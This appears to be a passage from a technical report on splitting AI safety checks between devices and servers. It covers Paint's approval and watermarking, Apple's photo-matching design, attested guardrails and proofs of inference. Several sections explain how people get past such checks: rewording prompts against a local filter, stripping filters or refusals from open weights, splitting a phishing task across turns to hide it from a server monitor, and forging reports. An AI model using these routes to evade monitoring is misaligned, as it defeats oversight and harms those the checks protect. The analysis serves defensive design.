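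Ang and Jiang's plans include strict controls on what leaves the vault, so that an assistant could read a calendar inside it and release only a summary. They present these controls as a way to protect private data, but a content check could also run at the point where data leaves the vault.

Apple already enforces one rule this way. Help Net Security's *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (2026) describes isolated areas that process sound and images without exposing them to the main operating system. A controller releases the full camera or microphone data only after confirming that the warning indicator is on and has been visible for long enough, so even a compromised operating system should be unable to record the user secretly. This shows that a device can make the release of data conditional on a check, although checking an indicator light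 is far easier than checking whether a paragraph is harmful.

### The device's owner as the adversary

Google and Apple built these systems mainly to protect device owners from attackers. A filter that stops the owner from getting something has to withstand the owner, who holds the device, can take as long as they need and can choose what else to install.

Isolation helps here too, but less. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 studies of attacks and defences for models on devices. They write that isolation makes attacks harder but that numerous studies have found ways around it. About half of the defences they found address the theft of models and other intellectual property, the subject of only a quarter of the attack studies. Roughly a third of the attack studies concern adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model fail,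 but the review found no defence study for those. Protecting the weights helps keep a filter in place, but a device's owner who finds wording that fools the filter can get past it without stealing the weights.

For most owners, using another model is easier. The filter in the Foundation Models framework applies only to requests that go through the framework, so it doesn't cover an app that includes its own freely downloadable model. On a PC, the owner can install such a model themselves.

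Anyone who runs downloadable weights can leave out the filter that accompanies them, because the weights are a file of numbers and the filter is a separate program or a separate, much smaller file. In ToRA, for example, Zibakhsh and colleagues took care that their checker would not affect what the main model writes. That is good engineering, since the checker can't make answers worse, but it also means that a user who switches it off gets the same answers and gains 3.5% in speed.

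Training a model to refuse builds the safeguard into its weights, which makes it only slightly harder to remove. Zhou and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the parameters can weaken a model's refusals through further training. A filter on an open-weight model therefore depends on the person running the model agreeing to keep it. It can still help a company that provides a chatbot to its staff, or a parent who has set up a child's laptop, because they control the machine and want the filter there.

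### What local checks give up

A server's operator can respond to a new jailbreak by changing the filter once for everybody. A filter on a device can change only when the device receives an update, and some phones stop receiving updates while people are still using them. The delay depends on the kind of filter. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) describes an Android 17 feature that sends phones new rules for spotting apps that behave suspiciously. A short list of rules is easy to send this way, but a retrained classifier is larger, and its developer has to test it on many kinds of device.

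The local filter keeps working in airplane mode, when no server can check anything, but an attacker can also experiment on it in private. SAFESHIELD missed 12% of harmful prompts. If every rewording of a request had an independent 12% chance of getting past such a filter, at least one of ten attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. This figure is rough because rewordings of the same request aren't really independent. A run of blocked attempts from one account would stand out on a server, but attempts on a device can stay hidden from everyone except the attacker. Wording that works can then spread to everyone with the same version of the filter.

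A device also has access only to its own user's activity. If 300 accounts send the same strange string of characters within an hour, a server can recognise an attack that would not stand out on any one phone. Many filters lack even the user's own history. SAFESHIELD, for instance, checks each request separately, so it could not detect a harmful task spread over several days. A phone could store past conversations for this purpose, but they would be a tempting target for anyone who gained access to the phone.

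### What local checks protect

Some checks can only run on the device. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, for example, so its servers can't look for scams in the text. Google DeepMind and Singapore's government technology agency are developing an on-device model that looks for signs of fraud in chats on apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram and warns the user during the conversation. The Straits Times' *Google DeepMind, GovTech developing first-of-its-kind scam detection AI model for Android users* reports that the model will read conversations only with the user's consent, and that neither Google nor the government will have access to them. Singapore lost $410.6 million to scams in the first half of 2026. A filter on users' phones could reduce that loss without a central system that reads private messages.

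This filter protects the phone's owner, who wants the warning. So unlike a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, it doesn't have to be secured against the owner. Much of the pessimism about on-device checks applies only to filters that restrict the owner.

Privacy is also a strong reason to keep ordinary conversations with an AI model on the device. People ask these models about illnesses, debts and failing marriages. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that checks all of them on a server processes 9,999 harmless ones for each harmful one. If a conversation never reaches the server, the operator's employees cannot misuse it, thieves cannot steal it from there, courts cannot demand it from the operator, and the operator cannot find new uses for it that users never agreed to.

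Whether a local check is private depends on where its verdict goes. The same scam detector would be a surveillance tool if an update made it report suspicious conversations to the police. Isolation can help to control what gets out. According to Help Net Security, when Apple's HomeView device recognises a face or voice, only the person's identifier, position and a confidence level leave the isolated area. The company that writes the software can still change these limits, so users depend on outsiders being able to inspect it.

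### When two models share a conversation

When an app routes each request separately, one conversation can involve both models. A turn here means one request and its answer.

Google offers four routing modes for Android apps. "Prefer on device" uses the local model and switches to the server if that model is unavailable or can't handle the request. "Prefer in cloud" uses the server and switches to the local model only when the device is offline. The other two modes use only the device or only the server, and return an error if it isn't available. Developers can also write their own routing rules, based on things like battery level, network delay or the difficulty of the request. Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses custom rules for its proofreading and rewriting tools.

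Developers for Apple's devices can also combine local and server models, and Apple (2026) advises them on how to fall back gracefully when its server model isn't available.

The local model and the server's model can follow different policies, and the user may not notice which one has answered. The models differ in size and training, and often in the filters around them, so one may answer a request that the other refuses. Developers who test the safety of only one model therefore leave part of their app untested.

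Monitoring suffers more, because the server's monitor sees only the turns that reach the server. Imagine that someone asks for four things in turn:

1. a friendly letter from a bank to a customer
2. a list of the details that banks use to confirm identity
3. a sentence asking the customer to reply with those details
4. a more urgent tone

Each request could be innocent, but together they produce a phishing letter. If the phone handles the second and third requests, the server receives only a bank letter and a request to make it more urgent.

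Suppose the app keeps each turn on the device with probability 60%, independently of the other turns. The server then receives all four turns about 2.6% of the time (0.4^4), two or fewer 82% of the time, and none 13% of the time.

These numbers can change considerably depending on how the app works. Many apps send a model the conversation so far so that it can interpret the latest request. If this app included the local turns in every call to the server, the server would have the whole conversation whenever the last turn went there, which happens 40% of the time. But this would also remove much of the privacy that the user gained by keeping those turns local.

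Real routing isn't independent either. An app that sends only difficult requests to the server will tend to keep short, simple ones on the phone, and a careful attacker can break a task into those.

### What the device could report

The device has every turn, including the server's answers, so a monitor there could process the whole conversation. The device could then send the server information about the turns the server didn't receive, without sending their text.

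**Verdicts.** The device could send the result of its local filter, perhaps with a category such as "fraud", and the server could add these up for each account. Even a short verdict can be sensitive, because a label such as "self-harm" reveals something very private about the user. Many verdicts would also be wrong. If a filter flagged 10.5% of harmless prompts, as SAFESHIELD did, and its errors were independent, 36% of harmless four-turn conversations would produce at least one alarm. A filter that judges each turn separately would also pass all four steps of the phishing letter. A single verdict on the whole conversation would be more useful.

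The device could report how many turns it had handled and how many its filter had blocked. These counts would reveal when and how much a person uses the app but almost nothing about the subject of the conversations, so they would not reveal the phishing letter. They would show when the server's record is incomplete. If the server has received two turns and the device reports four, half the conversation is missing. Across many users, counts could also show that a new version of the filter has started blocking far too much.

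**Summaries.** A sentence such as "the user is writing an urgent letter from a bank that asks for identity details" would give the server nearly all the information it needs, but it would also disclose the subject of the conversation, which the user may have wanted to keep on the phone. The summary's quality depends on the small model that writes it, and text in the conversation could trick that model into leaving out the important part.

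A sensible default might be to send counts, plus a verdict when the whole conversation scores well above the alarm threshold. The app could ask the user's permission before sending a summary. If the phone is offline, these reports will arrive too late to stop the answer, but they could still affect what the server does next.

All of them come from a device that the user controls. A modified app could report four harmless turns every time, and the server couldn't tell unless the device could prove which software had produced the report. Even a truthful report wouldn't stop the device from showing a local answer unless the device had to wait for the server's approval first.

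## Checks that need both the device and the server

With server approval, a device may generate or release an output only after a server permits it. The device still does the heavy computing, but the server can block the output before the user gets anything. Microsoft Paint uses a version of this for images it generates on the user's PC.

### How Paint gets permission to draw

Paint's Cocreator tool runs on Copilot+ PCs, which have a neural processing unit, a chip designed for AI models. Xusheng Li, a software engineer, expected Paint to have a server make its pictures, and took the app apart to check. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, found that the PC can make them itself but that Microsoft's servers are involved before it starts. The process has five steps:

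1. Paint sends the prompt and the chosen style to a moderation service in Microsoft's cloud. The request can also include the identifier of the user's previous generation.
2. The server replies with a revised prompt, two identifiers and a note of whether the prompt refers to a person. One identifier labels the request and the other is for a watermark.
3. The PC generates the picture with a version of the image model Stable Diffusion, and Paint runs safety checks on the result.
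4. Paint hides the watermark identifier in the picture's pixels.
5. When the user saves the picture, Paint attaches a signed record of its origin in a standard format called C2PA.

IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Paint e Foto inseriscono un identificatore invisibile nelle immagini AI* lists the contents of the server's reply and describes how Li reproduced the request using Paint's signed-in session. The server returned both identifiers even for a prompt about geometric shapes, so Microsoft doesn't reserve them for suspicious requests. According to CyberInsider, the C2PA record in one saved picture contained the same identifier as the pixels, so someone who strips the record leaves a copy of the identifier in the image.

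The hidden message has 144 bits. Of these, 128 are the identifier, and the rest are a fixed marker and a checksum for detecting errors. Paint writes each bit into the picture at least three times. Users can turn off the small Copilot logo that Paint adds to a corner of the picture, but doing so does not affect the hidden message.

### What Microsoft has confirmed

Microsoft's support page for these Paint features confirms this division of work, which it calls a "hybrid approach". Users must sign in and be connected to the internet. Microsoft collects device and user identifiers along with the prompts, and may suspend people who repeatedly try to create harmful images. It says it doesn't store the images. The page discloses the C2PA record, but not the watermark in the pixels or the server's role in issuing its identifier. Microsoft's *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art*, which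 covers a related tool, doesn't disclose the watermark or the server's role either.

*Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, a commentary on Li's findings, reports that Paint uploads the finished picture to get the C2PA signature. This is compatible with Microsoft's statement, since a server can delete a picture after signing it, but users have to trust that it does.

Nobody outside Microsoft has shown that the company can trace a watermark to an account. The identifier appears to be unique to one generation and doesn't contain a name or device number. To trace it, Microsoft would need a stored record connecting the identifier to the person who sent the prompt. The news article that nicolaasjan reposted in *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs* is more cautious than that title. It says Microsoft could trace a watermark "in theory", if it associates each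 prompt with its sender.

The inference is reasonable because Microsoft confirms that it collects user identifiers with prompts, and its server issues the watermark identifier in reply to a signed-in user's prompt. One extra database entry would link the two identifiers. But Li examined the software on the PC, not Microsoft's databases. According to *Models on Device*, Microsoft has not published how long it keeps these records and had issued no statement on the findings by 30 August 2026.

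### When the watermark fails

If Paint can't add the watermark, it fails closed, treating the whole generation as a failure and showing no picture. Microsoft's Photos app fails open in the same situation. It records an error but still gives the user the picture, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* also reports.

Suppose watermarking fails for one picture in 10,000, and each app makes a million pictures a day. Each day, 100 Paint users would get an error message instead of a picture, and Photos would release 100 unmarked pictures. 100 unmarked pictures in a million hardly matter if the failures are accidents. But someone who learned how to cause the failure could get as many unmarked pictures as they liked from Photos, and only error messages from Paint.

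The error that Photos records could reveal the gap afterwards, if it reaches Microsoft. Microsoft's Q&A page for Photos says the company collects data on users' prompts and on how the app and its models responded, but doesn't say whether this includes watermark errors. If the record stays on the PC, Microsoft can't tell how many unmarked pictures its app has released.

An app can also fail closed on one check and open on another. Photos fails open on watermarks, but it requires an internet connection and a Microsoft account so that online services can screen prompts, and it presumably generates nothing when it can't reach those services. Anyone assessing a product has to ask about each check separately, because a claim that "the system fails closed" may be true of only one of them.

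Failing closed makes an ordinary outage more disruptive, since a fault in Microsoft's moderation service could stop people from using a model that is already on their PC. This is a nuisance in a drawing tool but could be dangerous in an app that reads signs aloud to a blind user. The developer of the sign-reading app might reasonably let it keep running with a simpler local filter during an outage.

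### A signed approval, step by step

The fields that IlSoftware.it lists in the server's reply include no signature or expiry time. Paint may rely on its encrypted connection to establish that the reply is genuine. A stricter protocol would make the approval itself verifiable by the device and limit what the user can do with it.

When the user sets up the app, the device creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in a secure chip, and the public key, K, goes to the server. For each request, the device sends the prompt p and a random number n, and signs both with its private key. The server checks the prompt and perhaps the account's earlier requests. If it agrees, it returns an approval signed with its own private key:

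A = Sign(H(p), K, n, t)

Here H(p) is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the prompt, and t is the time the approval expires. Before releasing the output, the device's software verifies the server's signature and confirms that the prompt it ran has the hash H(p). It also confirms that the device holds the private key for K, that the device hasn't used n before, and that t hasn't passed.

Each part prevents a different misuse. Without the hash, an approval for "a cat in a garden" would work for any prompt. Without the device key, one person could obtain an approval and share it with thousands of others. The random number stops a device from using the same approval twice, and the expiry time stops people from stockpiling approvals before the rules change.

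If the server revises the prompt, as Microsoft's does, the hash has to cover the revised version. Otherwise, the user could get approval for the revision and then run the original. The expiry time needs a clock that the user can't turn back, which an ordinary PC doesn't have. The server also needs to read the prompt itself, because it can't determine from a hash whether text it hasn't seen before is harmful.

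Approving the prompt doesn't guarantee an acceptable output either, since an image model can produce a disturbing picture from innocent words. The server could instead check the finished picture and sign its hash. This would catch more, but the device would have to upload every picture before the user could have it.

### What the server has to hold back

The user's machine runs all the checks on a signed approval. Someone who can edit the program can remove those checks and still get the output, however strong the cryptography is. The approval requirement can stop that person only if getting the output also requires something that the server holds.

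| The server holds | A refused user loses | How the user might manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| A signing key | A signature that others can verify | Share the output unsigned, if nobody insists on a signature |
| A decryption key | Use of an encrypted model | Keep the key or a decrypted copy from an earlier session |
| The user's account | The services tied to that account | Open another account, or use software that needs none |
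| Part of the model | The output | Run a different model |

An altered copy of Paint can't forge Microsoft's C2PA signature. But the signed record identifies a picture as AI-generated, so someone who wants to pass the picture off as a photograph is better off without it. The signature would matter more if newspapers or social networks refused pictures without a signed record of their origin, since anyone who skipped the check would then lose an audience. Until that happens, a missing record is only weak evidence that a picture is AI-generated, because most genuine photographs don't have one either.

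Encrypting a model helps only if the key stays out of the user's reach. Li found four encrypted image models among Paint's files and decrypted all of them, because the keys were in the app's software. Keeping the key on a server until the server approves a request is better, but an ordinary PC has to decrypt the model in memory to run it. After one approval, the owner could copy the decrypted model and run it without asking the server again. Hardware that hides the decrypted model from the PC's owner would make copying harder.

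An account gives Microsoft some leverage over people who want to keep using its tools. It does little to restrain a determined user, who can download versions of Stable Diffusion for free and run them in other programs without contacting Microsoft.

By contrast, Paint's Image Creator tool uses DALL-E, an OpenAI model that runs in the cloud, so a refused request produces no picture, even for a user who has modified Paint. For pictures made on the PC, Microsoft's approval is enforced only against people who use an unmodified copy of the app. Those are probably nearly all of Paint's users, so the check can still prevent a great deal of casual misuse.

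### Whether the approval is worth the prompts it collects

*Models on Device* gives several reasons for companies to keep these controls on a server even when the model runs on the device. Filters are quicker to update on a server, a server can keep signing keys away from users, and companies may have legal duties to mark AI-generated content wherever the model runs. Microsoft's server can also track someone who keeps rewording a refused prompt, because Paint can include the previous request's identifier with the next one.

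Another benefit is the ability to trace a picture after it has spread, though this depends on several conditions. If police found a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl and suspected that someone had made it with Paint, Microsoft would need to read the watermark, to have kept the record for that identifier, and to have connected it to an account. The account would then have to lead to a real person.

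Reading the watermark may be the hardest part. The C2PA record names InvisMark, a technique from Microsoft researchers. *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the detector recovered more than 97% of the hidden bits correctly, although it isn't clear that Paint uses the same method as the paper. Tracing a picture requires the whole identifier. If each of 144 bits had an independent 97% chance of surviving, only about 1% of pictures would return the full identifier without errors (0.97^144). Taking a majority vote among three copies of each bit would raise this to about 68%. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide. A mark that only had to show that AI made the picture could tolerate many more errors.

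The main drawback is that every prompt leaves the PC, including those from people who chose a local model for privacy. Someone might use Paint to illustrate a diary or a story about their own abuse. Microsoft's statement that it doesn't store images offers little reassurance if the prompts describe what the images show. Users also can't generate pictures offline, even though the whole model is on the laptop.

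Another drawback of the identifier is that it could expose the maker of a lawful picture, such as an anonymous cartoon about a politician. The article that nicolaasjan reposted compares it with the tracking marks that manufacturers once built into laser printers, which alarmed privacy advocates. Clubic's *À quoi sert le code caché que Paint glisse dans chaque image* points out that European rules on marking AI content require a sign that AI made it, not a way to trace its author.

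Microsoft's server could screen prompts without issuing unique identifiers, and Paint could add the same mark to every picture. That mark would show that a picture is AI-generated but not which request produced it. The server could also issue unique identifiers without reading prompts. The case for screening prompts is stronger, since it can stop a harmful picture before it is made. Unique identifiers are harder to justify while Microsoft hasn't told users about them or said how long it keeps the records.

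### Apple's plan to match photos without reading them

Paint's server has to read every prompt to check it. In August 2021, Apple announced a check in which the server could read a photo only if it matched a list, and only after several matches. Apple never launched the plan, which did not involve AI models, but it is still one of the most detailed public designs for dividing a check between a phone and a server.

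Apple wanted to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a number that is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. It would compare the hash with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Apple scrambled the list with a secret number so that a phone's owner couldn't read it or find out whether a photo had matched.

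The comparison used private set intersection, a technique for finding the items that two lists share without revealing the others. In simplified form, let x be the photo's hash and s the hash at the corresponding place in Apple's list, each converted to a point on an elliptic curve. Such points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers, but working backwards to find the multiplier is impractical. Apple keeps a secret number a and gives the phone two points, P = a·s and L = a·G, where G is a public point. For each photo, the phone picks random numbers b and c and computes

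Q = b·x + c·G

S = b·P + c·L

The device encrypts a record about the photo with a key derived from S, and sends the encrypted record and Q to the server. The server multiplies Q by its secret to get a·Q = ab·x + ac·G. Since S = ab·s + ac·G, a·Q equals S only if x equals s. The server can therefore open the outer encryption of a matching photo's record, but for any other photo it gets a key that doesn't work.

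A second layer of encryption stopped the server from reading the first few matches. Each record contained a small copy of the photo, encrypted with a key belonging to the account, and one share of that key. Under this method, called threshold secret sharing, the server could rebuild the key only after collecting enough shares.

Take a threshold of three and suppose the account's key is the number 7. The phone hides it in a curve, f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x², and each matching photo reveals one point on that curve. Three matches might reveal f(1) = 12, f(2) = 23 and f(3) = 40. Only one curve of this kind passes through three given points, and the server can calculate where it starts:

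f(0) = 3·12 − 3·23 + 40 = 7

With only the first two points, the server can't determine the key. If the third point were 41 instead of 40, the key would be 8. The real scheme uses remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes every possible key equally likely until the last share arrives. Phones would also have sent some fake matches, so that Apple couldn't tell how many real matches an account had while it was below the threshold.

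In its August 2021 security review, Apple gave an initial threshold of 30 matches and claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was below one in a trillion per year. Apple reported three false matches in a test on 100 million photos, but assumed a much higher rate of one in a million when it set the threshold. At that rate, a library of five million photos would have five false matches on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more false matches is about three in 100 trillion, well within Apple's claim.

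The weak assumption in the calculation is that errors on different photos are independent. Someone may have hundreds of nearly identical photos, and an error on one could repeat on the others. The calculation also doesn't cover pictures that someone has deliberately altered to cause a match. Apple planned to have employees look at the matching images before it reported anyone, which would have protected people from many such errors.

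### The dispute over scanning on devices

Many security researchers accepted that the cryptography worked but still opposed the plan. In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, published in October 2021, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued that scanning on devices creates a tool for mass surveillance. A list of hashes can include a banned political cartoon as easily as an abuse image, and the phone's owner can't tell which it contains. They also argued that criminals could alter images to avoid a match, while everyone else would have a scanner on their phone.

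Two Princeton researchers, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, raised a similar concern after building a system of this kind. They warned in the *Washington Post* that a government could repurpose it for censorship.

Apple replied that it would include only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. Every iPhone would have the same list, and Apple would publish a fingerprint of it so that outsiders could detect a substitution. Apple also said it would refuse any government's demand to add other material, and that the system would check only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, which users could turn off.

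These safeguards differ in strength. The published fingerprint would have made a secret change to the list detectable, but wouldn't have revealed what any hash represented. Requiring two organisations would have made it harder for one government to add an image secretly, if auditors could compare the sources. Apple's refusal to expand the list was a promise that a new law could have overridden. Apple could also have removed the limit to iCloud uploads with a software update.

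Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of the hash function from Apple's software and produced different images with the same hash. Apple answered that the extracted version wasn't final, and that a second, secret hash on its servers would catch such false matches before an employee saw them. This reasonably addressed the problem of false alarms, but not the researchers' worry about who would control the list.

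Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and said in December 2022 that it had abandoned it. In an August 2023 letter to a child-safety campaign group, Apple gave reasons much like those of its critics. It wrote that scanning everyone's private cloud storage would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one type of content could lead to demands to search for others.

The same dispute extended to messaging in Europe in May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order companies to detect child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted services. A company ordered to check end-to-end encrypted messages would probably have had to scan them on users' phones before they were encrypted.

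The European Parliament's position of November 2023 excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from these orders. In November 2025, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the compulsory orders from its version but supported letting companies continue to scan voluntarily. Critics of the Council's text feared that its requirement to reduce the risk of abuse could still pressure companies into scanning on devices. The two institutions then had to negotiate a common text before the law could pass.

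## Proving to the other side that a check ran

A modified phone app can report that its filter passed every message, and a company can switch off its server's filter and still claim to run it. In both cases, the other side needs evidence that a particular check ran on a particular text. Remote attestation can supply some of that evidence because it comes from the machine's hardware rather than whoever controls the machine.

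### How remote attestation works

Suppose someone asks a company's chatbot about a medicine and wants proof that the company's published filter checked the reply. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a procedure that would provide it:

1. The server loads a program, f, that contains the filter. As the program enters an enclave, the hardware computes its hash, m. Changing one line of the program changes m.
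2. The program takes the question x, gets an answer from the chatbot and applies the filter, which gives the final reply r. The chatbot's own instructions can stay secret.
3. The program computes a second hash, d = Hash(x, r), and passes it to the hardware.
4. The hardware signs m and d together.
5. The user's device checks the signature. It hashes the published program and compares the result with m, then hashes the question it sent and the reply it received and compares that with d.

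The first hash identifies the program and the second identifies the exchange. Anyone can infer that the filter ran by reading f and confirming that it applies the filter before it computes d, but the hashes alone don't show this.

The user's device also needs a reason to trust the signing key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the machine derives this key from a secret in its hardware. A chain of certificates links the signing key to a root key that the manufacturer or cloud company publishes, and each certificate is a signed statement about the next key. For an AMD processor, the chain ends at AMD. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the company's enclaves, users then trust AMD to have built no back door into the chip, to keep its root keys safe, to issue authentic certificates and to write firmware without exploitable flaws.

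A genuine attestation can be out of date. A server could prove on Monday that it runs the published software, replace the software on Tuesday, and keep sending Monday's attestation. The usual remedy is a nonce, a random number n that the user's device picks for each request. The program includes it in the signed hash, d = Hash(x, r, n), so no earlier attestation can contain it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving what a commercial AI service ran, uses nonces from the client to stop a provider from replaying stored replies. Jin and colleagues instead create a new attestation for each question.

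Without a nonce, the hash should at least cover the question. One version of Jin and colleagues' system, a chat demonstration, signs only the reply. If the chatbot answered "Yes, that dose is safe" to a question about an adult, a dishonest developer could present that attested reply to someone asking about a baby, and the attestation would still verify.

Large models usually run on a graphics processor (GPU) next to the main processor, and both need attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the user checks signed statements from both Intel's and Nvidia's hardware. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted session only after every check in the chain has passed.

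### A test with a working agent

Jin and colleagues built their system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can answer messages on chat platforms such as Telegram. They considered a developer who runs such an agent for other people, keeps its instructions private, and claims to filter what it does.

The agent runs in a Nitro Enclave, an enclave on Amazon's cloud. A published program inside the enclave starts first, and the hardware measures it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards. The agent can reach a language model only through a small relay in the published program, and the relay applies the filter to inputs, outputs and tool calls. The researchers tried two filters. Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta, classifies text as safe or unsafe. Loki looks for factual claims in a reply and checks them by searching the web.

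To test the verification, the researchers changed a line of the filter's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the reply 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should. These tests confirm that the researchers assembled the parts correctly, but did not include an attack on the enclave itself.

The enclave slowed things down noticeably, though not enough to spoil a chat:

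| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Reply, in the Llama Guard test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Reply, in the Loki test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating an attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The price rose much more, because a Nitro Enclave keeps its entire software, including a small operating system, in memory and so needs a larger machine. That machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small machine that can run OpenClaw without an enclave. Over a 30-day month, that comes to about $138 instead of $7.50, which a business could easily afford but a hobbyist might not.

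Skipping the filter in this demonstration is detectable, because a developer who skips it can't produce a valid attestation. On Telegram, though, the user has to ask for the attestation and then check it. The check would be enforced if the user's app required an attestation with every reply and hid replies that lacked one, because a developer who skipped the filter would then lose the audience.

### Proof that a weak filter ran

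Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe items in the test. The other 46% would have reached the user with a valid attestation attached. Only 59% of the items it flagged were actually unsafe. Loki caught 81% of the false statements but also rejected 39% of the true ones. These figures support Jin and colleagues' warning against presenting their system as a proof of safety.

A dishonest developer can privately try several unsafe replies against the public filter, as a phone's owner can with a local one, and send the user one that passes. The filter rejects 54% of unsafe replies, so if attempts were independent, at least one of three would pass 84% of the time (1 − 0.54³). The attestation doesn't show how many replies the filter rejected first.

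The enclave in the test also did not cover the models, because GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent, and Llama Guard 3 both ran on outside services. The attestation therefore showed that the program sent text to those services and acted on their answers, but not which model produced the answers. The published code can verify that it has reached the genuine service, but the user has to trust the service beyond that. Running the filter model inside the enclave would remove this dependence but would presumably need a larger, more expensive machine.

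The agent is another weak point. OpenClaw can execute commands, and the hardware doesn't measure the developer's part of the agent, so a malicious agent might find a way around the filter from inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the developer to text instructions, with no code.

### Why a phone has more difficulty proving things

Attestation works well when a phone needs to verify a server. The phone can refuse to send anything until it has checked the server's software, as iPhones do with Apple's servers. Companies already use attestation widely to let servers verify phones, but for a narrower purpose.

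Apple's App Attest service certifies that a key belongs to a genuine copy of a developer's app on a genuine Apple device. The app then signs its requests with that key. Google's Play Integrity service gives the developer's server a verdict on whether the app matches the version in Google's store and whether the phone passes Google's checks. Both services can also tie their statements to a specific request. App Check, which developers can put in front of a cloud model, can use either service.

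Neither service checks whether a filter ran on a given message. If the genuine app always filters a message before reporting on it, a report from that app is indirect evidence that the filter ran. But this evidence concerns the app as installed, and someone who controls the phone may be able to change what the app does once it is running.

Game companies face the same problem with players who cheat on their own computers. *TPM-Attest* (2026) describes a system for Linux PCs in which a security chip helps a player's machine prove to a remote server which software it has loaded. The system hashes each file when it starts but doesn't examine the computer's memory afterwards, so a player can change a running program without changing the hashes. A filter on a PC could likewise load correctly and then stop working.

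An enclave on the phone could provide stronger evidence. Suppose it contained the filter and produced this statement for each exchange:

σ = Sign(m, v, c, n, Hash(x, r, u))

Here m is the hash of the filter's code and v is the filter's verdict. The counter c goes up by one with every answer, n is a nonce from the server, and u is a random number that the phone keeps secret. The server would receive the verdict without the text. Because u is secret, the server can't find the text by hashing likely messages and comparing the results.

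A device's owner can leave out some of its reports, and the counter would let the server detect the gaps. If the server received reports 41, 42 and 45, the numbers would show that two were missing, even if the phone had been offline at the time.

As with Google's planned vault for Android, the model would have to be inside with the filter. Otherwise the owner could give the filter a harmless conversation to approve while the model outside answered a different one. The signing keys would also need care, because a key unique to one phone would let every server identify that phone.

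### What physical access does to attestation

Everything so far assumes that the signing key never leaves the hardware. In 2025, researchers used three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to show that this assumption can fail when an attacker has physical access to a server. SecurityWeek reports that the first two worked only with an older type of memory, but that TEE.fail also affected the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. According to SC Media, TEE.fail used cheap equipment and could extract the keys that sign attestations. Nvidia's protection for GPUs relies on those enclaves, so the researchers could also defeat its attestation.

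Someone with a stolen key could use a machine with no filter to sign a statement that the published filter had approved a reply. The user's device would check the signature and both hashes and find nothing wrong.

The chip makers replied that their enclaves were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's notice on the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), excludes physical attacks of this type from what the company promises to prevent. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and planned no fix, and added that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside the laboratory. AMD's firmware now checks the memory for one kind of tampering at start-up and includes the result in the attestation, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation also endorse its machines, so that users no longer rely on the hardware maker's signature alone.

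In a data centre, the company with physical access to the hardware is usually also the one the enclave is supposed to keep out. *AMD SEV-SNP* acknowledges that its security model trusts this company not to attack the hardware but distrusts the software the company runs on it. This makes some sense because an administrator can change software remotely without being seen, whereas tampering with hardware requires someone to open a machine in a building with guards and cameras. Enclaves still protect against hackers and dishonest staff without physical access to the machines, even if they can't fully protect against a host determined to cheat.

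The 2025 attacks were on server processors and don't carry over directly to phones. But a phone's owner can work on the device for months with nobody watching, so anyone who designs an attested filter to restrict the owner has to plan for an opponent with unlimited physical access. The makers of the server chips decline to promise protection against such an opponent.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

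A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker's keys. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs for language models. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) describes how it works. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof without receiving the weights. A provider could use the same method to prove that a filter model had produced a verdict.

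Several systems have made these proofs much faster, including FlashProve, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). Their speeds are only roughly comparable because their hardware and models differ.

| System | Model tested | Proving speed | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens a second | 17 seconds |
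| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | About 44 tokens a second | 19 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | About 1.4 tokens a second | 1 to 3.7 seconds |

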